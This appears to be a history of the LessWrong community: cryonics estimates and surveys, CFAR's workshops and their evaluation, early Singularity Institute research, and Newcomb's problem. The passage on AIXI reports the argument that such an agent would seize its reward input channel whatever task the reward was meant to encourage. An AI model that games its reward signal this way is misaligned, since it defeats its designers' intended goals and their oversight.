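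The argument also requires memories to be stored in the brain's structure and not in its electrical activity, which stops at death. There is good evidence for this. In some operations, surgeons cool the patient and stop the circulation. The brain's electrical activity disappears, and the patient later wakes up as the same person. Another reader replied that a few minutes in the cold is very different from decades in liquid nitrogen.

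To limit the damage, technicians replace the blood with cryoprotectants, chemicals that prevent ice from forming, and lower the temperature to −196 °C. Freethought Blogs' *How to live forever* (2015) quotes Alcor's staff on a case abroad in which they would normally have removed the head, but left it attached because they worried about how customs officials would react to a frozen head in a box. They shipped the whole body on dry ice.

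Future technicians would then repair the body or, as Hanson expected, scan the brain and run an emulation. Yudkowsky thought people could accept cryonics without believing that a copy would be the same person, because a machine could read the brain and then put the same atoms back in their old places. He also argued, however, that "the same atoms" means nothing in modern physics.

The last part of the argument is that cryonics is affordable. Yudkowsky paid $120 a year for membership of the Cryonics Institute, an American provider, and $180 a year for life insurance. His policy would pay $250,000, of which he needed $50,000. He thought Alcor, the more expensive organisation, would need about $120,000. He was 29, and insurers charge little at that age because few young customers die.

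### An expected-value calculation

Hanson had argued about cryonics with Cowen, with whom he had written about disagreement. Cowen thought cryonics so unlikely to work that he saw no use in estimating the probability of each part. Hanson considered this a way of avoiding the argument. In *Break Cryonics Down*, from March 2009, he listed ten conditions that would all have to be met by 2090 for cryonics to work for someone who died soon after he wrote and was frozen with a cryonics organisation's usual quality. He gave one condition a probability of 50% and the others 80% each, assuming in each case that the earlier conditions had been met.

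| Step | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation survives and keeps advancing | 80% | 80% |
| The organisation keeps the patient frozen | 80% | 64% |
| Someone is willing and allowed to pay for revival | 80% | 51% |
| Scientists can model each relevant type of brain cell | 50% | 26% |
| Freezing preserved the details the models need | 80% | 20% |
| Scanning is cheap and precise enough | 80% | 16% |
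| Software can reconstruct most of the connections | 80% | 13% |
| Computers can run the result in real time | 80% | 10% |
| The emulation finds its life worth living | 80% | 8% |
| The patient would identify with it as much as with a child | 80% | 7% |

The exact product is 6.7%, and Hanson said that about 6% seemed right to him. This sounds much less optimistic than his December post, where he called it more likely than not that most people who die today could live on. That earlier claim depended on freezing preserving enough information and on someone eventually achieving emulation, and it set no date.

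He then asked what a 5% chance would be worth to someone earning $50,000 a year. He valued a year of life at twice the person's income, or $100,000. At a discount rate of 2% a year, an endless series of such years is worth $100,000 / 0.02, or $5 million. He halved this because the person might only half identify with the emulation:

0.05 × 0.5 × $5,000,000 = $125,000

This was about the price of the most expensive cryonics arrangement at the time, so at 5% that arrangement roughly broke even, and any cheaper one was worth more than it cost.

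The result depends heavily on Hanson's choice to discount the years after revival but not the wait before it. Applying the same 2% rate to the 81 years from 2009 to 2090 lowers the value to about $25,000, half of what Yudkowsky had set aside for the cheaper provider. Hanson's choice is defensible, since a frozen person doesn't experience the wait. But people usually care less about benefits that are far in the future, and someone who does could accept all ten of his probabilities and still reasonably decline to sign up.

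### How extra steps shrink the answer

Other members made their own lists, and the totals differed widely. *Rationality, Cryonics and Pascal's Wager*, an early LessWrong post, defends cryonics against the charge that it resembles Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God, in which a huge reward outweighs any doubt about whether it exists. The post uses five steps. *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* (Kaufman, 2011) lists 31 ways cryonics could fail, from botched paperwork (3%) to a freezing process that does not preserve everything (50%).

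The third column below is the chance that would produce the same total if every step had it.

| Estimate | Steps | Typical chance per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pascal's wager post | 5 | 74% | 1 in 4 |
| Hanson | 10 | 76% | 1 in 15 |
| Kaufman | 31 | 82% | 1 in 567 |

Kaufman was slightly more optimistic than the others about the typical step. His answer is the lowest because he had more of them.

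A commenter on Kaufman's post remarked that this kind of analysis can only lower the estimate. Any step can be split into smaller steps, each with its own chance of failure. If people never give a step more than a 99% chance, even a sound plan with 100 steps gets at most 37%. The steps also overlap. A society rich enough to build the scanners can probably afford to use them, so treating the two as separate risks counts the same danger twice. Kaufman tried to avoid this by making each estimate conditional on the earlier ones, but that is hard to do intuitively 31 times.

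Short lists have the opposite problem. In a 1978 experiment, researchers gave people, including experienced mechanics, a list of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how likely each was. When the researchers left out several major causes, people added too little of the missing causes' probability to "other". Someone who considers only five ways for cryonics to fail will probably overlook some of the rest in the same way.

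*More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (Kaufman, 2012) reports how Kaufman and five other members went through a list of 24 questions on a bus back from a meetup in New York. Their estimates of the overall chance of success ranged from 65% to 1 in 1,500. They disagreed most about whether current methods preserve everything that matters. One passenger put the chance of failure here at zero, and Kaufman put it at 95%.

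### A superintelligence as the reviver

Hanson's calculation doesn't mention superhuman AI. For members who expected an intelligence explosion, most of his later steps merged into one. A friendly superintelligence would be able to invent the scanners and the software, would have plenty of computing power, and would want to revive people who had asked for it. Commenters on Kaufman's second post also suggested that it could infer missing parts of a brain from whatever was left. The calculation then becomes much shorter:

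P(revival) = P(AI goes well) × P(still frozen when it arrives) × P(enough information survives)

With illustrative values of 30%, 80% and 50%, the result is 12%. If the chance that AI goes well is 3% instead of 30%, the result drops to 1.2%. Freezing offers no protection against an unfriendly superintelligence, which would treat a tank of frozen bodies like any other matter. This gave cryonicists a personal reason to care about friendly AI.

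The case for signing up also depends on when a friendly AI is expected. If it arrives soon, the cryonics organisation doesn't have to survive for long, but a young member will probably still be alive and won't need cryonics. A healthy 30-year-old has only a few percent chance of dying before 50. In *Cryonics support is a cached thought?*, a recent LessWrong thread, one participant recalculated the best age to sign up, keeping a 5% chance of revival but assuming that medicine defeats ageing by 2040 or 2050 and that people would then live for about 4,000 years before dying by accident or suicide.

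### How many members signed up

Yudkowsky counted about 1,400 people who had signed up for cryonics by late 2008, or roughly one in five million people worldwide. LessWrong surveyed its members on whether they had signed up and how likely they thought it was that an average person frozen at the time would be revived.

| Survey | Respondents | Signed up | Wanted to, but had not got around to it | Median estimate | Mean estimate |
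|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 3 (1.8%) | not asked | 10% | 22.3% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 47 (4.3%) | not asked | 10% | 21.1% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 44 (3.7%) | 178 (15.0%) | 8% | 18.5% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 66 (4.0%) | 265 (16.2%) | 10% | 22.8% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 64 (4.3%) | 272 (18.1%) | 10% | 22.3% |

Four percent is far above the sign-up rate among the general public, but it's low for people who had read the arguments. The median respondent had not signed up, but usually gave cryonics a 10% chance of working, twice the level at which Hanson thought it was worth buying. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates.

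Yudkowsky expected this gap. He called the delay "cryocrastination" and guessed that more people had died while meaning to sign up than had ever been frozen. In *Normal Cryonics*, he estimated that at most one in ten people who accept the idea do the paperwork. The *2014 Survey Results* roughly fit this estimate. Of the 1,013 members who had signed up, meant to, were considering it or had no provider nearby, about one in 16 had signed up. As a small incentive, Hanson offered an hour's conversation on any topic to anyone who had newly signed up, according to *Robin Hanson's Cryonics Hour*.

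Yudkowsky also tried moral pressure. After an event where ordinary families had enrolled their children in cryonics, Yudkowsky (2010) told parents who had not done the same that he no longer believed their excuses, writing "you're just a lousy parent". The post drew 964 comments. One commenter disliked the tone of *You Only Live Twice*, which they thought read like an attempt at religious conversion.

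Confidence in cryonics does not explain very well who signed up. In 2011, members who had signed up gave an average estimate of 21%, compared with 27% among those still considering it and 14% among those who had rejected it. The pattern was similar in 2023, when the median was 17.5% among people who had signed up, 30% among those putting it off, 10% among those considering it and 5% among the uninterested. Respondents in 2023 had to assume that no catastrophe would destroy civilisation first, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Age may account for some of the pattern. Young people tend to have less money and less reason to hurry, and they can expect the methods to improve before they need them.

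### Veterans and newcomers

Scott Alexander, who ran the surveys under the name Yvain, noticed that experienced members were more likely than newcomers to have signed up for cryonics, even though they thought it less likely to work. In 2013, 13% of experienced members had signed up, while none of the newcomers had. Experienced members gave cryonics an average 15% chance of working, compared with 21% among newcomers. Among newcomers, 48% rejected the idea of signing up, compared with a quarter of experienced members.

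Alexander's explanation was that time on LessWrong had taught people to take good bets even when they would probably lose. A newcomer who thinks cryonics will probably fail doesn't sign up, while a veteran with the same opinion multiplies the small chance of success by the large benefit and buys the insurance. If he was right, the site had made people both more sceptical and more willing to act, as its founders wanted.

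There are more mundane explanations. Veterans had had more time to finish the paperwork, and many had arrived as committed transhumanists. The drop in belief is also uncertain, since it was only marginally significant in 2013 and Alexander found no link between time in the community and belief in cryonics in the 2012 data.

Another member, Mitchell Porter, pointed out that averages can mislead here. He found that the 2013 veterans who had signed up gave an average estimate of 26%, while those who hadn't gave 12%. The veterans who bought cryonics were therefore mostly the ones with more confidence in it, and a larger number of doubters had pulled down the group's average. This weakens Alexander's explanation but doesn't refute it, because newcomers with equally high estimates had not signed up.

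The pseudonymous essayist Gwern tested this in *LessWrong and cryonics*, pooling 3,920 responses from the five surveys and using karma as a measure of experience. Members with more karma were slightly more likely to have signed up or to be leaning that way (a correlation of 0.06) and gave slightly lower estimates (−0.04). Both correlations are in the direction Alexander described, but each accounts for less than half a percent of the variation. A member's estimate predicted interest much better than karma did, with a correlation of 0.27.

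Gwern also noticed that estimates varied less among members with high karma and seemed to settle around 12%, which counts against the idea that experienced members signed up out of overconfidence. To test this, he wrote code for two models. In the first, experience affects signing up only by changing a person's estimate. In the second, it also has a direct effect, as Alexander's explanation requires. *LessWrong and cryonics* includes the code but reports no result.

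### Organisations, money and identity

A frozen person depends on an organisation that may have to survive for centuries after their death, and few organisations have lasted that long. The Cryonics Society of France was the largest outside the United States in the late 1960s. Decades later, its former president showed a visitor a list of its officers and directors, nearly all of whom had died without being frozen. Cryonics organisations could also fail if medicine cures ageing before anyone can revive the frozen, because they will run out of new customers. They are still small, with a little over 200 people in storage at Alcor and about 200 at the Cryonics Institute, according to Centauri Dreams' *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?* (2024).

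For *Cryonics Chances*, Hanson (2024) polled his followers on eight steps that must succeed for cryonics to work. The median respondent gave an organisation a 2.7% chance of keeping someone frozen for long enough, the lowest figure for any step, compared with an 8.5% chance that freezing saves enough information. The median for the whole process was about 0.06%. Hanson thought respondents were much too gloomy about the early stages, since they expected about 69% of customers to die in the wrong circumstances, far worse than the industry's record.

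Kaufman raised a different objection, that the money could do more good elsewhere. He thought that even with a 50% chance of revival, $300 a year would prevent more deaths if he gave it to VillageReach, a health charity working in poor countries. So he counted cryonics as spending on himself. He would have paid at most $10,000 a year for certain revival, so at $300 a year he needed odds of at least 1 in 33, and his own estimate was far below that. Yudkowsky insisted in his post that wanting to live isn't selfish, and he wished that everyone would sign up. That answers a charge of selfishness, but it doesn't show that $300 does more good spent on cryonics than given to VillageReach.

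Caplan, Hanson's colleague, rejected the last line of Hanson's table. He did not think an emulation of Hanson would be Hanson, and a zero at that step makes the whole product zero. On Econlib, Caplan recalls Hanson telling him that "there are limits to what you can choose to identify with". Caplan suggested that Hanson work on overcoming those limits, perhaps with psychiatric drugs, so that he could identify with something more durable than a person. When the *New York Times Magazine* wrote about Hanson's family and his wife's objections to his plans, a reply on Econlib (2010) argued that other people mostly value Hanson for his ideas, which an emulation could produce just as well.

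### Damage to the brain

The objection that moved Kaufman to 95% came from a LessWrong commenter who worked on the biochemistry of synapses. They wrote that much of the information about the strength of a connection is "irretrievably lost" once the membrane around it distorts. The positions, concentrations and chemical state of the proteins at a synapse also matter. Even ideal robots would need thousands of years to restore all this manually, and the molecules would drift in the meantime and undo the work.

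Defenders replied that the commenter had shown why a synapse would be hard to repair, when cryonics only requires that someone be able to work out what it was like. The information is lost only if two different brains would end up in the same frozen state. This is the right question, but the defenders had no measurements either, and an appeal to what a superintelligence might infer can excuse almost any amount of damage. *A survey of anti-cryonics writing* compares the layperson to a general who hears of a tank that runs on sand and finds the idea plausible because he knows too little to judge it.

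Readers of Hanson's original post raised more ordinary problems. Brain tissue starts to degenerate after several minutes without oxygen, and the paperwork after a death can take hours. Cryonics teams also had little practice, having frozen only about a hundred people in four decades, whereas surgeons in training perform many operations under supervision.

Research has since made parts of this dispute testable. In 2025 a team in Erlangen, Germany, reported cooling thin slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, into a glass-like solid without ice. After rewarming, the cells produced electrical signals again, and their synapses could still strengthen in the way neuroscientists associate with learning. This is direct evidence against the view that such cooling inevitably destroys synapses. But these slices were fresh, and a thin slice absorbs and releases protective chemicals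 far more easily than a whole human brain.

Also in 2025, researchers published a survey of 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that a preserved brain's structure could in theory be enough for an emulation. These answers make the premise respectable, but the respondents didn't agree on which physical details matter, and the question didn't cover anything else on Hanson's list.

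An alternative to freezing is chemical fixation, which bonds the brain's proteins in place. Hanson argued in 2024 that fixed brains could be stored near room temperature, even buried in a casket, so no organisation would have to look after them. He guessed that this would cut the chance of saving enough information from 8.5% to 5% but raise the chance of lasting long enough from 2.7% to 50%, making the combined chance about 11 times higher. Clark (2024), in *Fwd: Cryonics Chances*, forwarded the essay to an extropian mailing list and largely agreed. In an older message that he reposted there, he accepted that any region the chemicals fail to reach will decay, while in cryonics it would at least freeze.

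The company Nectome combines the two methods, fixing the brain before cooling it. Fixation works best if it begins at death or almost immediately after, so Nectome has planned its service around medically assisted dying. This avoids hours of delay but limits the service to people who can choose when to die. No known method can restart fixed brain tissue, which leaves emulation as the most likely route to revival.

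Cryonics has recently attracted attention on LessWrong again. In March 2026, members posted an interactive expected-value calculator and an invitation to a cryonics sign-up party, and a post called "Less Dead", which links to Yudkowsky's 2008 post, received 555 points. Nectome has also paid a LessWrong author to write about cryonics and Nectome's own project.

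## 2009 to 2016: teaching rationality through fiction, meetups and workshops

Yudkowsky ended the Sequences in the spring of 2009 with essays on making rationality a skill people could practise. In "A Sense That More Is Possible", he asked why so many cities have martial arts schools while none has a school of reasoning. Part of his answer was that martial arts students can spar to find out who is better, and nobody had an equivalent for reasoning.

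In "Schools Proliferating Without Evidence", Yudkowsky described how psychotherapists had founded one school after another without showing that patients did better in one than in another. Teachers of rationality could easily do the same. He wanted tests that could compare two teaching methods, and eventually tests that could grade students accurately even if they tried to cheat.

Alexander doubted that there would be much benefit to measure. In "Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great", from April 2009, he agreed that the essays had made his thinking clearer. But he saw no sign that successful people tended to have studied rationality formally, and he guessed that the correlation between advanced rationality and success was closer to 0.1 than to 1. He thought he and his friends mostly failed because they didn't do what they already knew they should.

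Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute replied with "Extreme Rationality: It Could Be Great", arguing that the potential gains were worth pursuing. Ten years later, Jacob Falkovich compared rationality to basketball. If everyone forgot that people can train at basketball, he argued, the best players would be the most talented ones, and nobody could tell from watching them whether training works. This is a fair reply to Alexander's point about history, but it is also a reason to expect visible results once people start training.

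### The Harry Potter novel

Yudkowsky's most popular piece of teaching was the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published free online, a few chapters at a time, from February 2010 to March 2015. In J. K. Rowling's books, the orphaned Harry grows up with an aunt and uncle who hate magic. In Yudkowsky's version, the aunt has married an Oxford professor, so Harry arrives at the school of magic with a scientific education and starts running experiments on spells.

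An early chapter uses a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Harry tells Hermione that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule and lets her test other triplets before she guesses it. She tries triplets that fit her first idea, gets a "yes" each time, and announces the wrong rule. The real rule is that the numbers must increase. A triplet like 4, 6, 8 fits both rules, so the "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' theorem and should not have made her more confident. To test her rule, she needed to try a triplet that it forbids.

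The novel also introduced readers to transhumanism. Its Harry considers death an enemy that people should defeat, and he argues at length with the headmaster, who thinks it wise to accept death. Near the end, Yudkowsky left Harry surrounded by enemies with nothing but his wand, and gave readers 60 hours to find a way out. He would have published a shorter and sadder ending if they had failed, but they succeeded.

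In the *2011 Survey Results*, 196 respondents (18%) had found LessWrong through the novel. The share rose to 22% in 2012 and 25.6% in the *2014 Survey Results*. By 2014, nearly 60% of respondents had read all of the novel published by then, twice the share who had finished the Sequences. These figures cover only people who stayed long enough to fill in a survey, so they leave out the many readers who enjoyed the story and never visited the site. The novel also affected how outsiders saw the community. One respondent who was asked to describe LessWrong in 2012 wrote, "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter."

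### From meetups to workshops

Readers also met in person. About 23% of those who answered the survey question in 2011 had been to a LessWrong meetup, and about a third had by 2014, though only one in ten respondents went regularly. Some groups discussed the essays, and others played games such as paranoid debating, in which a group has to agree on an estimate while one member secretly tries to mislead the rest. By 2014, 82 respondents had met a romantic partner through the community.

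In the summer of 2011, the Singularity Institute ran a one-week "minicamp" and a ten-week "boot camp" on rationality in the San Francisco Bay Area. Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate nonprofit that took over this work in 2012. Its standard workshop lasted four days and cost $3,900, although CFAR offered financial aid. According to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the summer programme SPARC began in August 2012, and in late 2014 CFAR tried a cheaper workshop of a day and a half and held its first workshops in Europe. In the 2014 survey, 109 respondents (7.3%) said they had attended a full workshop.

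### What the workshops taught

One exercise was calibration practice. A person is well calibrated if the things they are 70% sure of turn out to be true about 70% of the time. In the Credence Game, an associated computer game, the player picks one of two answers to a trivia question and states a confidence p. A logarithmic rule then sets the score, where p is the probability the player gave to the correct answer:

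points = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

The last column below gives the average score of a player who is really right 70% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | +49 | −74 | +12 |
| 90% | +85 | −232 | −10 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | −100 |

The player does best by stating their true confidence, and a few rounds of losing 564 points discourage people from saying 99% too casually.

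Other scoring rules also reward honesty, including the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the square of its error. In a comment on *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, a 2016 CFAR announcement, a reader explains why the logarithmic rule is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a basketball player a 90% chance of making each of three free throws, and the player makes them all. The total Brier penalty is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. A single forecast giving the equivalent 72.9% chance of making all three would have a penalty of 0.271², or about 0.073. Under the logarithmic rule, ignoring scaling, the total is the same either way.

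CFAR also taught implementation intentions, which it called trigger-action plans. Each plan names a specific event and a small action to follow it, such as "when I reach the lift at work, I will turn and take the stairs". This settles when to act, which a resolution to "exercise more" does not. The trigger should be hard to miss, and the person imagines the sequence repeatedly until the trigger brings the action to mind.

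This technique came from academic psychology and had good evidence behind it. In 2006, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that such plans had a medium-to-large effect on whether people reached their goals. But CFAR researcher Dan Keys cites a study in which the plans helped people less if they felt that others demanded perfection of them (Keys (2015), in *2015 Longitudinal Study*).

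CFAR developed a method called double crux for working through disagreements. A crux is a belief that would change your mind about the main question if it turned out to be false. In CFAR's example, two people disagree about whether schools should require uniforms. One thinks uniforms stop rich pupils from judging poor ones by their clothes, and would stop supporting the policy if they didn't. The other thinks uniforms don't have this effect, and would support the policy if they did. They can then look for evidence on that one point instead of arguing about uniforms in general.

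This is more practical than the agreement theorem that interested Hanson, which only shows that two ideal reasoners with the same prior would agree. But many beliefs have no crux. Someone who opposes uniforms for ten weak reasons could give up any one of them and still sensibly oppose uniforms.

### Were members better calibrated?

Calibration is one of the few parts of rationality that a survey can measure, so Alexander included questions on it. In 2011 he asked respondents when Isaac Newton published the *Principia* and how sure they were that their answer was within the allowed range of the correct date. On average they were 34% sure, and 42% were right, so as a group they were underconfident. But 28.6% of those who claimed to be 100% sure were wrong.

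In 2012 Alexander asked when Thomas Bayes was born, again allowing an error of 20 years. Average confidence was again 34%, but only about 16% were right. Of those who were about 50% sure, 17% were right. The results were just as bad among the roughly 210 people with at least two years in the community and 100 karma. Alexander asked "what are we even doing here?" if members hadn't learned to avoid the bias that was easiest to measure and train away.

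A single question can't support that conclusion, even with over a thousand respondents. Suppose a thousand people each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and it lands tails. None of their predictions came true, but they were all perfectly calibrated. Bayes's birth year is a milder case of the same problem. Because Bayesian statistics seems modern, respondents tended to make the same mistake and guess too late (the median guess was 1780, and the answer is 1701). The good result in 2011 also came from a single question, so it has the same limitation.

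The 2014 survey had ten questions on subjects from Norse gods to cell biology. Alexander thought respondents were horrendously underconfident on the easy questions and horrendously overconfident on the hard ones. On the question about the best-selling computer game, people who were 100% sure were right 44% of the time. He found veterans did no better than newcomers.

But a question counts as "hard" here because many people got it wrong, so they look overconfident on it almost by definition. In the comments on the *2014 Survey Results*, a reader pooled all ten questions for 1,141 people and reached a milder conclusion. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose for each ten-point rise in stated confidence. Perfect calibration would give 10.

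| Group | Number they expected to get right | Number they got right | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.79 | 4.40 | 9.1 |
| Had read the novel | 4.70 | 4.35 | 9.2 |
| Had read the Sequences | 4.69 | 4.46 | 9.3 |
| High test scores | 5.14 | 4.99 | 9.3 |
| Active in person | 4.55 | 4.29 | 9.6 |
| Had attended CFAR | 4.42 | 4.27 | 9.6 |

These are respectable results. CFAR attendees got slightly fewer answers right than the average respondent, but they also expected to get fewer right, which is what calibration training should produce. Reading the novel seems to have made almost no difference.

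It's still hard to give CFAR the credit. The analysis included only 91 attendees, and the reader did not test whether the differences in the last column could be due to chance. Attendees also chose to go, and someone willing to spend four days and thousands of dollars on a rationality workshop was probably already more careful about their beliefs than the average respondent. People who were active in person did equally well on this measure, and the two groups overlap. The measure also used only ten questions. Without the one about computer games, members with over 1,000 karma would have shown almost no overconfidence.

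### CFAR's studies of its own workshops

Admitting applicants at random is the standard way to deal with self-selection. CFAR did this once, in 2012, when it admitted 15 applicants to its early workshops and kept 17 as a control group. A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen. The lack of change in exercise was awkward because trigger-action plans seem well suited to it. Keys reports that emotional stability and self-efficacy, the belief that one can solve one's problems, did increase significantly.

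The trial was too small to settle much. With groups of 15 and 17, a difference would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant in a simple comparison, which would be a very large effect for a few days of classes. CFAR also measured many outcomes, so a few positive results could easily be due to chance. Salamon and her colleagues said that they had expected this and meant to use the trial to choose hypotheses for later trials. They did not write it up at the time, and when a member of the control group complained, CFAR conceded that this had been a mistake.

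CFAR dropped the control group from its next study to get a larger sample. It surveyed 196 people about a week before workshops held between February 2014 and April 2015, and 135 of them answered again roughly a year later. The table gives some of the changes, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | +0.45 |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | +0.41 |
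| Satisfaction with work | +0.36 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.24 |
| Happiness | +0.19 |
| Life satisfaction | +0.17 |
| Self-efficacy | +0.16 |
| Income | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Hours worked | −0.10 (not significant) |

Thirteen of the 24 measures improved significantly, compared with about one expected by chance. Participants reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days previously. The share in a romantic relationship rose from 58% to 67%.

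The study provided very little evidence about biased thinking. CFAR tested for poor calibration, anchoring and framing effects, but participants didn't show these biases clearly even before the workshop, so there was no clear bias to reduce. In the remaining question, a logic puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not, and participants had to work out whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

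Keys discusses several ways the positive results could mislead. People who benefited less may not have answered the second survey. If everyone who dropped out had gained nothing, the true effects would be 69% of those reported. Participants might also give answers that sound good, and a workshop teaches them which answers those are. Keys therefore advises putting less weight on the measures about planning for obstacles and making emotions helpful, which also showed the largest gains.

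Another possibility is that people sign up when their lives are going badly and would have recovered anyway. Keys asked five colleagues, without telling them why, whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point. Their answers averaged 0.4 on a scale from −10 to 10, so they had the impression of no strong tendency either way, but he had only their impressions to go on. He also found that people who answered after 15 months had improved no more than those who answered after six months. That is evidence against steady personal growth as the explanation, but not against a quick recovery from a bad period.

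Even if the workshops caused all of these changes, the gains are close to what Alexander guessed in 2009. His correlation of 0.1 is equivalent to a trained group scoring about 0.2 standard deviations higher than an untrained group of the same size, and the increases in happiness, life satisfaction and self-efficacy are all slightly smaller than that. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations is worth four days' work, but it would be hard to notice in any one person.

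Some participants were also sceptical, including one who recalled saying at a workshop in about 2012 that it was "almost all selection effects" and that they had come to meet people. Keys counted new friendships and a changed self-image as legitimate effects of the workshop. That is reasonable for a customer deciding whether to attend, but it doesn't show whether the classes work. One commenter has since suggested comparing CFAR's participants with people who attend a community gathering that has no rationality course. This would separate the effects of the teaching from those of meeting people much better than either of CFAR's studies did.

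### CFAR turns to AI safety

CFAR had described itself as "cause-neutral", meaning it taught people to think without telling them what to work on. In December 2016, it announced in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that it would focus on people working to reduce existential risk, and on AI safety in particular. It argued that AI safety needed people who could think well about it together more than it needed people who endorsed the cause. It planned to teach machine-learning researchers, effective altruists choosing a career, and people seriously interested in how thinking works.

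Its slogan for this was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". Readers pointed out that a higher Brier score means worse predictions.

They also had more serious objections. One donor planned to stop giving, because cause neutrality had protected the integrity of methods that were still developing. If CFAR's staff had already decided that AI risk mattered most, and worked and socialised with people who agreed, they would be tempted to promote whatever kinds of reasoning supported that conclusion. The Sequences warn against this as writing the bottom line first. Another reader thought the community could support two organisations and suggested starting a new one for AI. A former participant had been willing to attend partly because CFAR seemed separate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work on AI they doubted.

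CFAR replied that its general workshops would continue, partly because an independent community improves the methods and partly because it needed the income. Defenders added that anyone who wanted a cause-neutral organisation could found one, though a new organisation would have had to train staff and build a reputation, both of which CFAR already had.

Salamon found the change hard to describe. When Zolayvar (2016) posted a one-sentence summary of it, she answered that the real aim was "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and asked for help in saying this clearly. This apparently contradictory phrase is close to what Yudkowsky had said in 2009, when he hoped to recruit for his cause and thought he could do so only by caring about rationality for itself. But CFAR had now made the cause part of its mission, so participants had more reason to wonder what the lessons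 were for.

The change also affected what CFAR measured. In the thread *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a reader asked why CFAR's 2017 impact report had dropped the personality scales and other measures from 2015, and whether CFAR would track them for every group of participants. Without repeated measurements, nobody could tell whether the workshops were improving. In 2022, Salamon posted her thoughts on why CFAR had not made more progress on an art of rationality that works.

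By then CFAR had largely stopped running public workshops. It announced two pilots of its general workshop in September 2025, after about five years of what it called hibernation. One was set for California that November and the other for near Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and CFAR said it might run many more if these went well. It also asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality" instead of "the Center", because it no longer wanted to seem like the only place for this work.

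## 2010 to 2014: the Singularity Institute becomes a research organisation

When CFAR took over the Singularity Institute's rationality teaching in 2012, the institute had to decide what its remaining purpose was. Until then, it had mostly built an audience. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute consisted only of Yudkowsky from 2000 to 2004, and from 2006 its staff put more effort into outreach than research. Its budget for 2009 was $541,080, and in 2011 its offices were in four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

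The largest outreach project was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that began in 2006 with help from Stanford University and money from the investor Peter Thiel. It attracted people with a general interest in future technology, who could enjoy the talks without caring about friendly AI. One speaker was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected humans to merge with their machines. Another was Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, who used the idea of parallel universes to explain why he happened to be alive just before the Singularity.

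LessWrong was a better source of people who did care. Michael Vassar, who led the institute until 2011, had started a group in New York in 2006 and 2007. It became the largest LessWrong centre outside the San Francisco Bay Area, and several of its early members joined the institute's staff, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter*. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote for LessWrong, became a research fellow in September 2011 and executive director later that year. Members also gave money. In the site's 2013 survey, 1,191 people reported donating an average of $307 a year to the institute and CFAR, or about $366,000 in total. At least three quarters of them had given nothing, so a small number of donors accounted for nearly all of the total.

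### Friendly AI research without an AI

The institute published little research on friendly AI before 2013. MIRI lists a few non-technical works such as *Creating Friendly AI* and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three "somewhat technical" papers by Peter de Blanc and Daniel Dewey. Researchers took a mathematical description of an ideal agent and worked out what it would do. None of the work involved training a system or running an experiment.

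A common example was AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had defined. With unlimited computing power, it considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Yudkowsky saw two problems in the equations. The reward reaches AIXI through an input channel, so AIXI would get the most reward by seizing control of that channel, whatever task the reward was meant to encourage. The equations also place AIXI outside the world it models, so it could drop an anvil on its own head without expecting to stop thinking.

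De Blanc studied what happens to an AI's goal when its picture of the world changes. If the goal refers to atoms and the AI adopts a better physics without atoms, someone needs to have specified how to translate the goal. Dewey proposed agents that, instead of maximising a reward signal, learn from evidence what they should value. Work like this could expose a fatal flaw in a design before anyone built it, but could not establish whether real AI systems would resemble the designs.

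### Newcomb's problem

Much of LessWrong's most original technical work was on decision theory, and it started from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque one contains $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the player to take both. The predictor fills the boxes and leaves before the player chooses.

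Under evidential decision theory, people choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is right with probability p, the expected winnings are:

one box: p × $1,000,000

two boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

| Predictor's accuracy | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
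| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin for one box to come out ahead.

Under causal decision theory, people count only what their action causes, and the choice can't change what is already in the box. If q is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 for every value of q.

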